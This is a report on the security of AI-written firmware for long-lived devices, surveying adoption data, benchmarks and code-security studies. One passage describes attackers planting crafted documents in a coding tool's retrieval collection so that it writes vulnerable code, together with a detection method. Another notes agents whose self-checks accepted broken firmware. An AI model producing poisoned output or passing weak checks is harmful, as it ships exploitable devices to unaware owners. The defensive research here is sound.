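# AI-generated firmware and the security of long-lived networked devices

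## Firmware, its updates, and how AI-written code gets into it

Firmware is the software inside a device that runs its hardware and network services. Routers, security cameras, electricity meters and door locks depend on it. Many of these devices stay in use for ten years or more and get few updates. A vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a device do what its owner did not permit, can therefore last as long as the device.

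Firmware engineers now write part of this code with AI coding tools, which use language models to suggest, write or edit code. These tools range from autocomplete to agents that work alone. AI-generated firmware is firmware in which such a tool wrote at least part of the shipped code, whether or not a person reviewed it. A router with millions of lines of code meets this definition even if AI wrote only forty of them.

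### A sensor and a router

The firmware in a battery-powered temperature sensor is about as small as networked firmware gets. It runs on a microcontroller, a single chip with a modest processor, a little memory and often a radio. In *Giving Claude Code a Logic Analyser*, Molloy (2026) programs one such chip, Nordic Semiconductor's nRF52840, using Zephyr, an open-source operating system for small devices. The engineer compiles all the code into one file, the image, and writes it to the chip's permanent memory. Drivers (code that operates one piece of hardware) read the temperature. Other code encrypts and sends the reading, and a parser breaks the messages that come back into their parts. Often no barrier separates these pieces of code, so an error in the parser can disrupt everything else on the chip.

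A home router is a small computer whose firmware image holds a Linux kernel, drivers for the Wi-Fi and Ethernet chips, dozens of programs that assign network addresses or filter traffic, and a web server for the settings page. Little of this software comes from the company that sells the router, and the borrowed parts keep changing after the router ships. Version 5.10 of the kernel received over 31,000 changes after its first release, according to LWN, a news site that covers Linux development. Many of those changes concern hardware that a given router lacks, but a manufacturer that builds on 5.10 has to keep applying them, or choose sensibly among them, for as long as it promises security fixes.

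### From the chip maker to the brand

The chip maker sells its processor with a software development kit (SDK) containing drivers, an operating system adapted to the chip, sample programs, and the build files that turn these into a firmware image. A module maker puts the chip on a board with memory and an antenna, adapts the SDK to the board, and adds its own code. A brand buys the board or the finished product, adds a settings page and perhaps a phone app, and sells it. A product made by one company and sold by several brands under their own names is called a white-label device. Some chains are shorter. For example, a large router brand may work directly from the SDK.

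Each company can repair only some flaws. The chip maker can correct its SDK, but it usually has no connection to the devices in people's homes. The module maker can merge the correction and build a new image if it still has engineers and test boards for a product it may have stopped making years ago. The brand typically runs the update server and may also hold the signing key, the secret a company uses to prove to a device that an image is genuine. The brand can therefore often deliver fixes, but it cannot write all of them itself because chip makers supply some components, such as Wi-Fi drivers, only in compiled form. The owner can only install what the brand offers or unplug the device.

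### How an update reaches a device

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the router's settings page and tells the brand. An engineer writes a fix, merges it into the product's code, builds an image, tests it on real boards and signs it. The brand puts the image on its server. The router checks the server from time to time, downloads the new version and verifies the signature. Better designs write the image to a spare area of memory, so that the old version survives if the new one fails to start. The router then restarts. The sensor updates in much the same way, but it may have to fetch its image over a slow radio link through a phone or a hub, which drains the battery.

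Sometimes nobody writes a fix, because makers supply security updates only for a limited time, called the support period. When that period ends, the product reaches end of life, but it still works and stays on the network. In other cases, the chip maker publishes a corrected SDK, but the module maker never merges it or merges it only for this year's model. Devices can also keep running the old version after an update is available, because automatic updates are off or because a factory will not halt a production line to restart a controller. These delays add to one another, and researchers have measured them in routers and cameras.

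Black Duck (2025), which sells software security tools, commissioned a survey of 785 people who work on embedded software, the software built into devices. When asked what worried them most about releasing software with defects, 19.4% chose the cost of patching in the field, nearly as many as the 19.6% who chose harm to safety or the environment.

### Three types of flaw

A memory-safety flaw is an error, typical of C and C++ code, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory meant for the data. For example, a parser might set aside 64 bytes for a device name and then copy in a 200-byte name without checking its length. The extra bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to the name. This usually crashes the device, but it can also give the sender control of it. Memory-safety flaws account for most vulnerabilities in embedded software, according to *From experiment to production, AI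 settles into embedded software development*, a Help Net Security article about a survey by RunSafe Security, which sells protection against such flaws.

Command injection makes a device run text supplied from outside as a command. Many routers have a diagnostic page where the owner types an address and the router tests the connection to it. If the program pastes the typed text straight into a system command, anyone who can use the page can add commands of their own. The flaw requires a command interpreter, which Linux routers have but simple sensors often lack.

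A hard-coded credential is a password or key built into the firmware and identical on every unit. Someone who extracts it from one camera can use it on every other camera of that model. The owner usually cannot change it and may not know it exists.

Languages such as Rust and Go prevent most memory-safety flaws, and 80.4% of the organisations in the Black Duck survey had adopted at least one memory-safe language. That figure slightly overstates the industry's progress, because it includes companies that use Python for a new project while their older products stay in C. Memory-safe languages also don't stop developers from leaving a password in the source code or passing unsafe text to a command interpreter.

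### What AI coding tools write, and who checks it

For *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) interviewed ten senior experts at four companies that make communications equipment, electronics, energy controls and machinery. They name drivers and configuration files as work that AI can speed up, and their interviewees also use it to generate tests. *The Tireless Intern* (O'Flynn, 2026) covers agents that produce firmware and web interfaces and test code written for specific hardware. For *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching*, Abtahi and Azim (2025) worked in a laboratory setting and had models such as GPT-4 generate firmware for control tasks and for networking, which involves parsing messages from unknown senders.

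Some mistakes in these parts are easier to notice than others. A faulty driver tends to make the hardware visibly malfunction on the workbench. A carelessly written parser or settings page can work in every demonstration and still contain a memory-safety flaw or a command injection vulnerability. Mistakes in build files are easy to overlook because one changed line can switch off a compiler protection or pull in an outdated library without breaking any feature. A weak test can let errors in other code go undetected.

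Newer tools do more than suggest lines of code. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) presents a benchmark in which agents start from a plain-text specification, write, build, run and repair firmware, and decide when to stop. It covers two leading commercial systems and five smaller models that run locally. Molloy let an agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, write firmware and load it onto an nRF52840 board with no human at the keyboard. The agent could not see the board, so Molloy wired a measuring instrument to the chip's pins. In one evening, the measurements exposed two builds in which the agent's changes had not worked as intended. Such checks are valuable, but they cover only behaviour that somebody thought to measure, so an instrument that shows whether a light came on would not reveal an unsafe parser.

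AI-written code also enters firmware through code that vendors take from elsewhere, such as the Linux kernel. The kernel's developers adopted a written policy on AI contributions with version 7.0. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), contributors may use AI and should mark such patches with an "Assisted-by" tag, and a human must take responsibility for each patch. In July 2026 the kernel developer Jonathan Corbet counted 706 tagged changes in the first test release of version 7.2, about 5% of the total. He complained that contributors widely ignore the disclosure rule, so the real share is probably higher. A router company that bans its own developers from using AI tools will still ship AI-assisted code once its chip maker moves to a recent kernel.

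How closely people review AI-generated code varies a great deal. Some of the companies that Sun and Staron studied require internal approval before it goes into production, and an engineer at the machinery company said that a developer "cannot just take the code" and has to rewrite it. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that manual checks still decide what reaches production in software development generally. However, in Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), only 48% of 1,149 developers who use AI at work completely agreed that they always check AI-assisted code before committing it (adding it to the shared code). Another 27% somewhat agreed, which presumably means they usually check. Sonar sells code-checking tools, and its respondents work on software of every kind, not just firmware.

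Reviewers are also short of time. In March 2026 Black Duck (2026) surveyed 831 software engineers and operations staff about problems with AI-generated code, and 52% named manual review as a bottleneck. Security testing came next at 51%.

### What the adoption surveys measured

Most of the figures in circulation about AI and embedded software come from two 2025 surveys. RunSafe Security questioned more than 200 professionals in the United States, Britain and Germany who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure. It found that 80.5% use AI tools in embedded development and that 83.5% have put AI-generated code into production systems. The second figure is unexpectedly larger, perhaps because some respondents were answering for colleagues or suppliers, or had stopped using the tools themselves. The 83.5% includes people who had deployed such code only in limited cases, while nearly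 half of all respondents reported deploying it in several systems.

The sample probably leans towards people who are enthusiastic about AI. Help Net Security reported that practically everyone who did not already use AI was evaluating it, and nobody said they avoided it entirely. The most common use was testing and validation, at 28%, while code generation was at 19%.

The other widely repeated figure, that 89% of organisations use AI coding assistants (89.3% exactly), comes from the Black Duck survey, which the research firm Censuswide ran in June 2025. About a quarter of the organisations prohibit the assistants, but Black Duck reported that roughly three-quarters of those admit their developers use them anyway, so a written ban is poor evidence that a product contains no AI-written code. The organisations whose bans are ignored make up nearly one in five of the total, which fits the 18%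 that Black Duck gives elsewhere for use against company policy.

Both sponsors sell security products and benefit from alarming results, which is a reason for caution about how they frame the risk, though the adoption figures are plausible. A bigger problem is that neither survey measures what share of shipped code AI wrote. A company where one engineer asks a chatbot about a compiler error counts the same as a company where agents write whole drivers. Electronic Design's *Engineer Feedback on Careers and AI* reports the magazine's own 2025 survey, in which search and research was the main use of AI, named by 43% of engineers and programmers. Engineers can use AI this way without putting any AI-written code in a product.

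The samples also don't match the devices that matter most here. RunSafe's respondents work on power grids, vehicles and medical equipment, where safety rules are strict, and are a different population from the firms behind cheap white-label cameras. Among the embedded developers in JetBrains' *The State of Embedded Development 2025* (2025), 27% work on internet-connected products and 13% on home automation, so a survey of "embedded software" mostly covers other products. Corbet's count of kernel changes is closer to a measurement because it is based on actual code, but it covers only one component and only the contributors who disclosed using AI.

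### What AI could change

Engineers wrote memory-safety flaws by hand for decades, and plenty of that code is still running. Whether wide use of AI makes devices more dangerous depends on whether it changes how often flaws occur, how much code is written, how similar the flaws are, or how quickly they are fixed.

The number of flaws a team ships depends on both its flaw rate and how much code it writes. A team that halves its flaws per thousand lines but writes twice as many lines ships as many flaws as before. Security tests of AI-written code measure the flaw rate but not how much code teams produce. Sonar's survey respondents estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they committed in 2025, up from 6% in 2023, but this larger share doesn't show whether they wrote more code overall.

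The number of products a single flaw affects depends on how similar their code is. Help Net Security's article suggests that AI makes code more customised, so engineers rely less on common libraries and a fix for one product is harder to apply to others. Each flaw would then affect fewer products, but more separate fixes would be needed. However, if engineers at fifty companies give the same model similar prompts, they could all get the same faulty parser. Their products would then share a flaw without sharing a library through which to fix it.

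Repair speed determines how long a flaw stays open. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey for Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, in which AI agents had sped up the writing of code and moved the bottleneck to debugging, comprehension and maintenance. Repair is harder for long-lived products. One of Sun and Staron's engineers pointed out that a company can archive "the compiler from ten years ago, but not the LLM". A later engineer can still correct the archived source code, but may have no record of how it was written and no colleague who ever understood it. AI could also help that engineer by explaining old code or drafting a patch for a product that no longer has a team. The patch would still need a company with the signing key and a working update server, and an owner who installs it.

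## Laboratory tests of AI-written firmware

A few research groups have had language models write firmware under controlled conditions and then tested the code. Most checked only whether it worked, but some looked for vulnerabilities. One series of these vulnerability studies began with the parsers that handle network messages.

### Network parsers at the University of Waterloo

In 2024 Murray Dunne and Sebastian Fischmeister, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, studied network code that language models had written for embedded systems. The work covered PPP, a protocol that sets up a connection over a serial line or a modem, and AT commands, the short text instructions a device uses to control its modem. Developers may be tempted to have a model write parsers because, as Dunne noted in the announcement of a later seminar, network standards are public and well specified, so a developer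 can save time by using them as the prompt.

The two researchers fuzzed the code, feeding it large numbers of malformed inputs and watching for failures. According to Abtahi and Azim, who summarise the study, the models were useful for laying out protocol code but often left out boundary checks and mishandled pointers, the variables that hold memory addresses. They also made up pointer arithmetic, which can make a program read from the wrong place in a message, and checked the state of the protocol only in part. In PPP, the two ends have to agree on settings, and sometimes exchange a password, before any data flows, so a parser that does not track the state correctly can accept data too early.

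The models of 2024 are now several generations old, so failure rates from that time would be weak evidence of how current tools perform. The types of error are still worth understanding, and the missing boundary check is the easiest to follow in code.

The code that reads the overlong device name mentioned earlier is only a few lines of C. The first byte of the message gives the length of the name, the name follows, and the sensor has 64 bytes of memory for it.

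```c
struct device {
    uint8_t name[64];
    size_t  name_len;
};

int set_name(struct device *dev, const uint8_t *msg, size_t msg_len)
{
    if (msg_len < 1)
        return -1;
    size_t n = msg[0];               /* length claimed by the sender */
    memcpy(dev->name, msg + 1, n);   /* copy n bytes into the name */
    dev->name_len = n;
    return 0;
}
```

This works for ordinary messages. A phone app that sends the number 7 and the letters of "kitchen" gets a sensor named kitchen. But one byte can hold any number up to 255, and nothing compares that number with the 64 bytes available. If the sender claims a length of 200, the function writes 136 bytes past the end of the name, over `name_len` and whatever else the program keeps there. One line before the copy prevents it:

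```c
if (n > sizeof dev->name || n > msg_len - 1) return -1;
```

The first half of the line compares the claimed length with the space for the name, and the second half compares it with the number of bytes that arrived. Without the second comparison, a sender could claim 60 bytes and supply five, and the sensor would fill the other 55 bytes of its name with whatever lay next to the message in memory. If the sensor later reported its name to the phone app, it would reveal those bytes. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw that exposed passwords and keys on many of the world's web servers, was this kind of error.

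An engineer who tests the two versions with sensible names will see no difference between them. A fuzzer should trigger the flaw almost at once, because 191 of the 256 possible values of the first byte are larger than 64. But if the program overwrites a neighbouring variable and keeps running, as it may on a small microcontroller, a fuzzer that checks only for crashes will record nothing. Static analysis, which searches code for errors without running it, can catch the same mistake by tracing the length from the message to the copy.

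Dunne next applied static analysis to AI-written network code, focusing on memory management, and also explored the effect of different prompts. Dunne's resulting doctoral thesis, *Mitigating Risks to Dependability from Vibe-Coding C for Embedded Systems* (2026), lists buffer overflows, out-of-bounds writes and integer overflows among the faults in AI-written C. An integer overflow can defeat a boundary check that looks correct. If a program adds a position of 65,530 to a length of 10 and stores the sum in a 16-bit variable, the result is 4, which a check for overly large values would accept.

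Dunne concludes that models perform poorly at tasks that involve working directly with memory, and that scores on existing benchmarks for AI-written C do not reflect this weakness because the exercises are too far from real C programming. The thesis therefore introduces EmbedEvalC, a public set of C coding challenges based on real-world tasks, for future tests of models. The criticism is plausible, since a model can solve sorting exercises without ever having to check the length of its input.

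The thesis also proposes two methods that companies could use to check such code. The first is for AI coding tools that look up documents before they write. An attacker who gets a crafted document into that collection can induce the model to produce vulnerable code. To detect this, Dunne proposes "canary functions", which the company picks from its own code. The tool writes them again after new documents arrive, and the company tests whether new weaknesses have appeared. The second method is for companies that buy firmware without its source code. It uses the chip's power consumption during fuzzing to tell whether an input has produced a new response. Responses involving five or more memory-accessing instructions were consistently detectable, so the method might detect activity that never leads to a crash.

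### Protections that the specification leaves out

Firmware can be insecure because it contains an error, such as a parser without a length check, or because it lacks a protection that nobody requested. *HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models leave out such unrequested protections. The research team includes engineers from ZTE, a telecommunications equipment maker. The benchmark has 924 tasks, 325 in firmware C and 599 in Verilog, a language for designing chips. They cover 76 entries from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of flaw.

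Each task has a list of functional requirements, which describes what the code should do, and a list of security requirements, which describes the protections that good practice calls for. The model receives only the functional list, and the researchers keep the security list for the tests. In one example, a model writes a configuration register that software should be able to set only once. The register passes its read and write tests. However, other hardware can write to it by a second route that bypasses the processor and ignores the lock, so an attacker can still change the setting.

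A program that does not compile cannot be tested, so each model gets up to three rounds to fix compiler errors. In one version of the experiment the tests then run once. In the other, a second AI system first points out functional mistakes, without mentioning security, for up to five rounds. The results for four of the 18 models, with C and Verilog taken together, are typical:

| Model | Function, first attempt | Security, first attempt | Function, after repair | Security, after repair | Security, any of five |
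|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 43% | 98% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92% | 40% | 97% | 46% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 37% | 97% | 43% | 46% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 74% | 28% | 96% | 40% | 46% |

On the firmware C tasks alone, the models satisfied 38.31% of the security requirements. Each percentage is a share of requirements, not programs, so this does not mean that 62% of the programs were open to attack. A program can meet three of its four security requirements and still have a serious vulnerability, or miss one that would matter little in a particular product.

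Functional repair raised the security scores by 4 to 12 points across the 18 models. Models whose first versions of the programs were most often broken tended to gain the most, so part of the gain probably came from getting the programs to run properly. The security scores then stalled. Although every model met at least 93% of the functional requirements by then, none met even half of the security requirements.

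Repeated attempts improve the results only modestly. For each requirement, Chen and colleagues have a model write n versions, count the c versions that pass, and compute the chance that a random selection of k versions contains at least one pass. This chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. GPT-5.1 scored 45.8% for k = 1 and 53.9% for k = 5. If every protection had an independent 45.8% chance of appearing in each version, at least one of five versions would contain it about 95% of the time. The real figure is far lower because the model nearly always adds some protections and nearly never adds others. An engineer who asks the same model for another version will usually find the same protections missing.

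Changing the prompt had a larger effect. The researchers tried a general reminder to write secure code and a prompt that named specific classes of vulnerability. The general reminder produced noticeable gains for several of the large commercial models, and the specific prompt produced larger ones. Smaller open models barely improved even when the prompt named the flaw. Models with better general coding ability wrote more secure code when given a reminder, but without one, coding ability showed no significant correlation with security scores. The stronger models were evidently capable of adding many of the protections they had left out.

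The 38% figure is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate of firmware on sale. The models had no way to know that anyone wanted these protections, and Chen and colleagues did not give the same specifications to human engineers, who might also have left out many of the protections. The flaws concern locks, resets, debug ports and similar features close to the chip, so the benchmark provides little evidence about web pages or network parsers. The tests also miss some errors. When the team made small deliberate changes to correct code, the tests caught an average of 70.2% of the changed versions. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest security score after one attempt, also powered the agents that built the benchmark, which may have given it an advantage. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have come out since.

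### Abtahi and Azim's repair loop

If models leave out protections because nothing prompts them to add any, feeding security test results back to them might help. Abtahi and Azim built such a loop around GPT-4. Their firmware ran on FreeRTOS, a small open-source operating system for microcontrollers, inside QEMU, an emulator that imitates a processor in software. The loop works as follows:

1. The researchers extract the rules of a protocol from its documentation and list the threats to test for: buffer overflows, race conditions and denial of service. In a race condition, two tasks use the same data at the same time and corrupt it. Denial of service here means flooding the device with so much work that it freezes or falls behind.
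2. GPT-4 writes the firmware, which consists mainly of one task that reads a sensor and another that handles network messages. The network task supports MQTT, a common messaging protocol for connected devices, but detects and parses its messages only minimally.
3. Scripts check the syntax, build an image and start it in the emulator.
4. A fuzzing script sends random and malformed input. Two static analysis tools, Cppcheck and the Clang Static Analyzer, search the source code, and the firmware logs every deadline it misses.
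5. Another script searches the logs for signs of trouble, such as the word "overflow", a missed deadline or a frozen system, and the system assigns each problem to a CWE entry.
6. Three AI agents comment on the findings. One specialises in threats, one in speed and one in compliance with standards.
7. GPT-4 receives the error report and writes a patch. For a race condition it might add a mutex, a lock that lets only one task use the data at a time. The new version then goes back to step 3.

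In the evaluated sample, one round per error was generally enough, although some incomplete fixes and misunderstandings about hardware needed a person. The remediation rate was 67.3% with GPT-4 alone and 92.4% with all three agents. The difference is 25.1 percentage points; the "37.3% improvement" in the paper's abstract is relative to the GPT-4 rate. Most of the gain came from the threat agent, which raised the rate to 86.5% without the other two. GPT-4 seems to have needed a good description of the flaw more than anything else.

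The remediation rate is the number of flaws fixed divided by the number of flaws found. If a program contains 20 flaws, the tests find 10, and the model fixes 9, the rate is 90% even though 11 flaws remain. Abtahi and Azim do not report how many flaws they found or how many pieces of firmware they generated, so the 92.4% could be based on a dozen flaws or on hundreds.

The tests were also limited in what they could find. The paper's description of the method includes AFL++ and Syzkaller, two fuzzers that track which parts of a program each input reaches and use this to explore the rest. According to the results section, however, the experiment relied on injecting input and scanning text logs, with further coverage measurement left to future work. The paper's Security Coverage Index of 0.87, a weighted average of how much of the code the various tests examined, is therefore hard to interpret.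 A log search could miss the unchecked copy in the sensor example above if it damaged memory without freezing the system or printing an error, and only the static analysis tools could then find it.

Worst-case execution time, the longest that a task took in any test run, fell from 12.8 to 8.6 milliseconds. Jitter, the spread of those running times, fell from 345 to 195 microseconds. Timing matters for security because an attacker who can make a motor controller miss its deadlines can disrupt a machine without taking it over. With only the speed agent at work, the figures were slightly lower, at 8.4 milliseconds and 182 microseconds, so the security fixes appear to have added little time. But a task could run longer than it did in the tests, and the emulator does not reproduce the timing of a real chip with sensors attached. Abtahi and Azim acknowledge this and plan to repeat the work on physical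 boards. They also plan to compare the results with handwritten firmware, which they did not do in this experiment.

In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026) tested a similar loop on ordinary C exercises, using two small, older models. The results were less encouraging, with security warnings remaining on 15% and 19% of tasks after repair.

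### Tests of whether the firmware works

Far more effort has gone into testing whether the firmware works. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Embedded Systems Programming in Microcontroller-Driven IoT Applications* (2026), from the Technical University of Ostrava, covers 27 models and eight tasks on the ESP32, a microcontroller with built-in Wi-Fi. The easiest task was to read a weather sensor and show the values on a small display and a web page. The hardest was to send the readings to a cloud database and build a dashboard from them. The models worked in an ordinary chat window, without access to documentation.

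For the simple tasks, 19 to 23 of the models wrote code that compiled, but only three to five produced a working solution for the most complex ones. The most common failure was calling libraries or functions that do not exist. This is a nuisance for the developer but not much of a security problem in itself, because such code usually does not compile and so never reaches a device.

Two experienced evaluators scored the answers. Function counted for 54% of the score, the quality of the instructions for 29%, the output for 11% and creativity for 6%. Security was not a criterion, even though several tasks had the device run a web server or log in to a cloud service. A program with the cloud password written into its source code could have received full marks. Hard-coded credentials like this are normal in a prototype but are a security flaw in a shipped product.

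More recent models have overcome much of the difficulty of writing firmware that works. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, on 598 firmware tasks in November 2026. The tasks run on emulated versions of four microcontrollers, with simulated sensors, circuits and wireless connections. A hidden test changes the inputs at set times and checks how the hardware responds. For example, it might raise the temperature to 31 °C, press a button one second later, and check that the display reads 31 and an alarm light comes on.

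When the models had only a compiler, they got the code to compile in 99.7% of cases, but 19.9% of the compiled programs failed the hardware test. Zhao and colleagues describe a typical failure with a light sensor meant to switch between ultraviolet and visible light. The model set the wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode and always reported zero. Running the program did not expose the mistake, because zero is a normal ultraviolet reading indoors. The agent found the mistake only when it could turn up the simulated ultraviolet light and see that the reading stayed at zero.

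Letting agents run their programs and read the printed output raised the overall pass rate by only 0.9 percentage points, because the agents broke nearly as many working programs as they repaired. When they could also change the inputs and inspect the hardware, the pass rate rose to 89.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol's pass rate ranged from 95% to 100%, depending on the chip and software. The researchers compared a sample of their emulator results with tests on physical boards and found agreement in 98.3% of cases, so a careful emulator is a good substitute for hardware when testing whether firmware works.

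Zhao and colleagues also found that weak checks make a tool look better than it is. *AutoEmbed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented a system that picks libraries, writes firmware, loads it onto a real board and corrects it, and reported that the system completed 86.5% of more than 350 tasks. The system judges its work partly by messages that the firmware itself prints. On Zhao and colleagues' tasks, it passed between 67% and 82%, depending on the model. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap, but checks that relied on printed messages or on whether the code compiled accepted 25% to 39% of the broken programs.

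None of this grading tests security. Firmware with the unchecked copy would pass as long as the test used names of 64 bytes or fewer. The experiments still help explain the security results, because they show how much agents depend on feedback. The agents fixed nearly all compiler errors, which are explicit, and fixed hardware faults once they could trigger them. Chen and colleagues' models received feedback on whether the firmware worked and became very good at making it work, but most of the missing protections stayed missing. When Abtahi and Azim gave GPT-4 security findings, it fixed most of them. An agent with a good fuzzer and static analysis tools would therefore probably write safer firmware than the same agent with only a compiler, although none of these studies measured this for current models.

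AI models also have trouble moving old code to a new operating system. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 5,142 samples of application code, the part of firmware that sits above the drivers. Some tasks involved translating a program from one embedded operating system to another. Results depended heavily on the direction, and the average pass rate from Harmony to RT-Thread, both Chinese systems, was only about 17%. Many failed translations looked reasonable but misread a parameter, handled return values differently or dropped a condition that was implicit in the original. The study did not test for vulnerabilities, but a manufacturer that uses AI to move an ageing product onto a supported operating system should expect to lose some checks, possibly including security checks.

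### Would a memory-safe language solve the problem?

People often respond that models should stop writing C. Rust is the main alternative for firmware because it compiles to small, fast programs and doesn't need a background process to clean up memory. It also blocks memory-safety flaws.

The first is at compile time. Every piece of data in a Rust program has one owner, and the compiler keeps track of which other parts of the program may use it and for how long. It rejects a program that could use memory after releasing it, or in which two tasks could change the same data at once without a lock. The second applies while the program runs. An array in Rust carries its length with it, and the program compares every access with that length. A direct translation of the faulty copy would be:

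```rust
dev.name[..n].copy_from_slice(&msg[1..1 + n]);
```

The programmer has again forgotten to check `n`. But if the sender claims 200 bytes, the program stops before it writes anything, because the array holds only 64. It also stops if the message is shorter than the sender claims. A microcontroller usually restarts when its program stops this way, so an attacker could still take the sensor offline repeatedly. This is a vulnerability, but a much less serious one than letting the sender overwrite memory.

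Rust may suit AI coding tools particularly well because it turns many memory errors into compiler errors, the kind of feedback that agents already handle best. This is an inference from results on EmbedGym, whose tasks use frameworks based on C and C++. The security experiments described above did not include Rust either, so there is no comparable measurement of AI-written Rust firmware.

The strongest evidence for Rust comes from Google's Android operating system. In November 2025 Google reported that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20%, mostly because it wrote new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages while leaving much of the old code in place. In about five million lines of Rust, Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000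 per million in Android's C and C++. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage because people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code, but the gap is several thousandfold, so Rust would still be well ahead after allowing for this. Google also withdrew Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes.

A maker of cheap cameras should not expect Google's numbers, because Google has a large security team and controls most of the code it ships. Firmware also needs more unsafe code, Rust's term for sections where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's safety checks. Drivers need it to reach hardware registers, and any Rust program needs it to call a library written in C. A model stuck on a compiler error could also use an unsafe section to get rid of it. Reviewers can at least search for the word `unsafe` and read those sections first, which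 is easier than reviewing a whole C program for the same mistakes.

Memory-safe languages do not rule out command injection or hard-coded credentials, although Rust's standard library makes injection less likely by encouraging programmers to pass a command and its arguments separately. Many of the protections in HardSecBench would be missing in Rust too, because a memory-safe program can still leave a register unlocked or a debug port open if nobody tells the model to secure them. Chen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from finding that the models did about as badly in Verilog as in C, which suggests that the failures came more from not recognising risks than from the language.

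The largest obstacle is manufacturers' existing code. Chip makers' SDKs are mostly written in C, and some components come only in compiled form. A company can have an AI agent write a new settings page or message parser in Rust and still ship a Wi-Fi driver and network software in C. Messages from outside pass through that C code before they reach the Rust parser. Rewriting it would require the chip maker's cooperation, and for a ten-year-old product there may be no one left who would pay for the work.

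## Security tests of AI-written code in general

Researchers have tested the security of AI-written code more often in ordinary software than in firmware. Most of these tests involve web applications or small PC programs. How far the results apply to firmware depends on how similar the tested code is to firmware. A C program that reads files from unknown senders has a lot in common with a message parser in a router, while an online shop written in Java has very little.

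### GitHub Copilot and the first user studies

GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a developer types, in June 2021. That summer Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave it 89 unfinished programs to complete, choosing tasks in which an obvious solution could contain a known type of flaw (*Asleep at the Keyboard?*, 2021). About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. In the main part of the experiment, the figure was 50% for C and 38% for Python.

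Some of the tasks resembled code found in routers. One asked for a web page that tests the connection to an address the user types in, and 15 of Copilot's 23 suggestions allowed command injection. In two C tasks that passed a user's text to a system command, 40 of 43 suggestions had the same flaw. The surrounding code also affected the results. For a page that checks whether a user is a moderator, half of the suggestions contained hard-coded credentials. When the unfinished program already loaded its database password from outside the code, only one of 22 suggestions contained them.

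Nobody reviewed those suggestions before the researchers judged them. In practice, developers can edit or reject an assistant's suggestions, and two user studies in 2022 examined what happens when they do.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, most of them students, five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, the family of models behind Copilot, and 14 could not. In the encryption task, 21% of those with the assistant wrote a secure solution, against 43% of those without it. In a database task, 36% of the assisted group wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, in which text from a user alters a database query, against 7% of the others. Yet the assisted participants rated their answers as more secure than the others rated theirs. The sample was small,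 and after an adjustment for experience the difference across all tasks fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, had 58 people, nearly all students, write a shopping-list program in C, half of them with suggestions from a Codex model. The researchers tested whether the assisted group's rate of critical flaws was more than 10% above the other group's, and concluded that it was not. The 10% is therefore an upper limit, although *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites it as if it were the measured increase.

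The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Perry and colleagues' only C task was inconclusive too. The assistant often answered that task in JavaScript, and no participant copied its output directly. In their other tasks, security often depended on one decision, such as which encryption library to use. The assistant tended to suggest a poor option, and many participants accepted it. Sandoval and colleagues' shopping list task required dozens of small checks on pointers and text lengths, which students often left out of code they wrote themselves. In the assisted group's programs, 63% of the flaws were in code that people had typed themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. Sandoval and colleagues' participants also had two weeks and a set of functional tests, while Perry and colleagues' had at most two hours.

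Writing a message parser for firmware is similar to the shopping-list task, while writing a login page or setting up an encrypted connection is closer to Perry and colleagues' tasks. An assistant of that period might therefore have left parsers about as unsafe as before while making login pages less secure. Today's tools are much more capable and write far larger pieces of code, so the size of either effect has probably changed.

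### Larger tests from 2025 and 2026

Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) tested only C and C++ code in *LLM-CSEC*. They wrote 84 prompts based on the CWE entries for those languages and gave them to ten models. CodeQL, a static analysis tool from GitHub, flagged between 5% and 35% of the files, depending on the model and the instructions. Buffer errors were common. The most frequent warning was for ignoring a function's return value, a careless practice that is often harmless.

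These percentages do not describe current tools, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and most are small. The percentages may be too low even for those models. CodeQL can analyse C code only if it compiles, but Shahid and colleagues divided the number of flagged files by all the files a model produced, including those that did not compile. Llama 2, which had the lowest rates, was also among the models that produced the most files that did not compile.

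*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) describes how IOActive, a security consultancy, tested 27 models and coding tools. Each received 730 requests that were worded like a developer's everyday messages and didn't mention security. IOActive's automated detectors rated 31.6% of the 19,710 resulting programs as fully vulnerable. The rate was 40.7% for C++ and 18.5% for C.

The result for C is weak evidence that models write it safely. It rests on 11 prompts, and 21 of the 55 vulnerable C programs came from a single prompt, for which most models wrote a secret into the source code. Flood's figures on memory safety are also inconsistent. The introduction rates memory safety as 100% secure, but a table of results lists 61.1% of the samples tested for buffer overflows as vulnerable.

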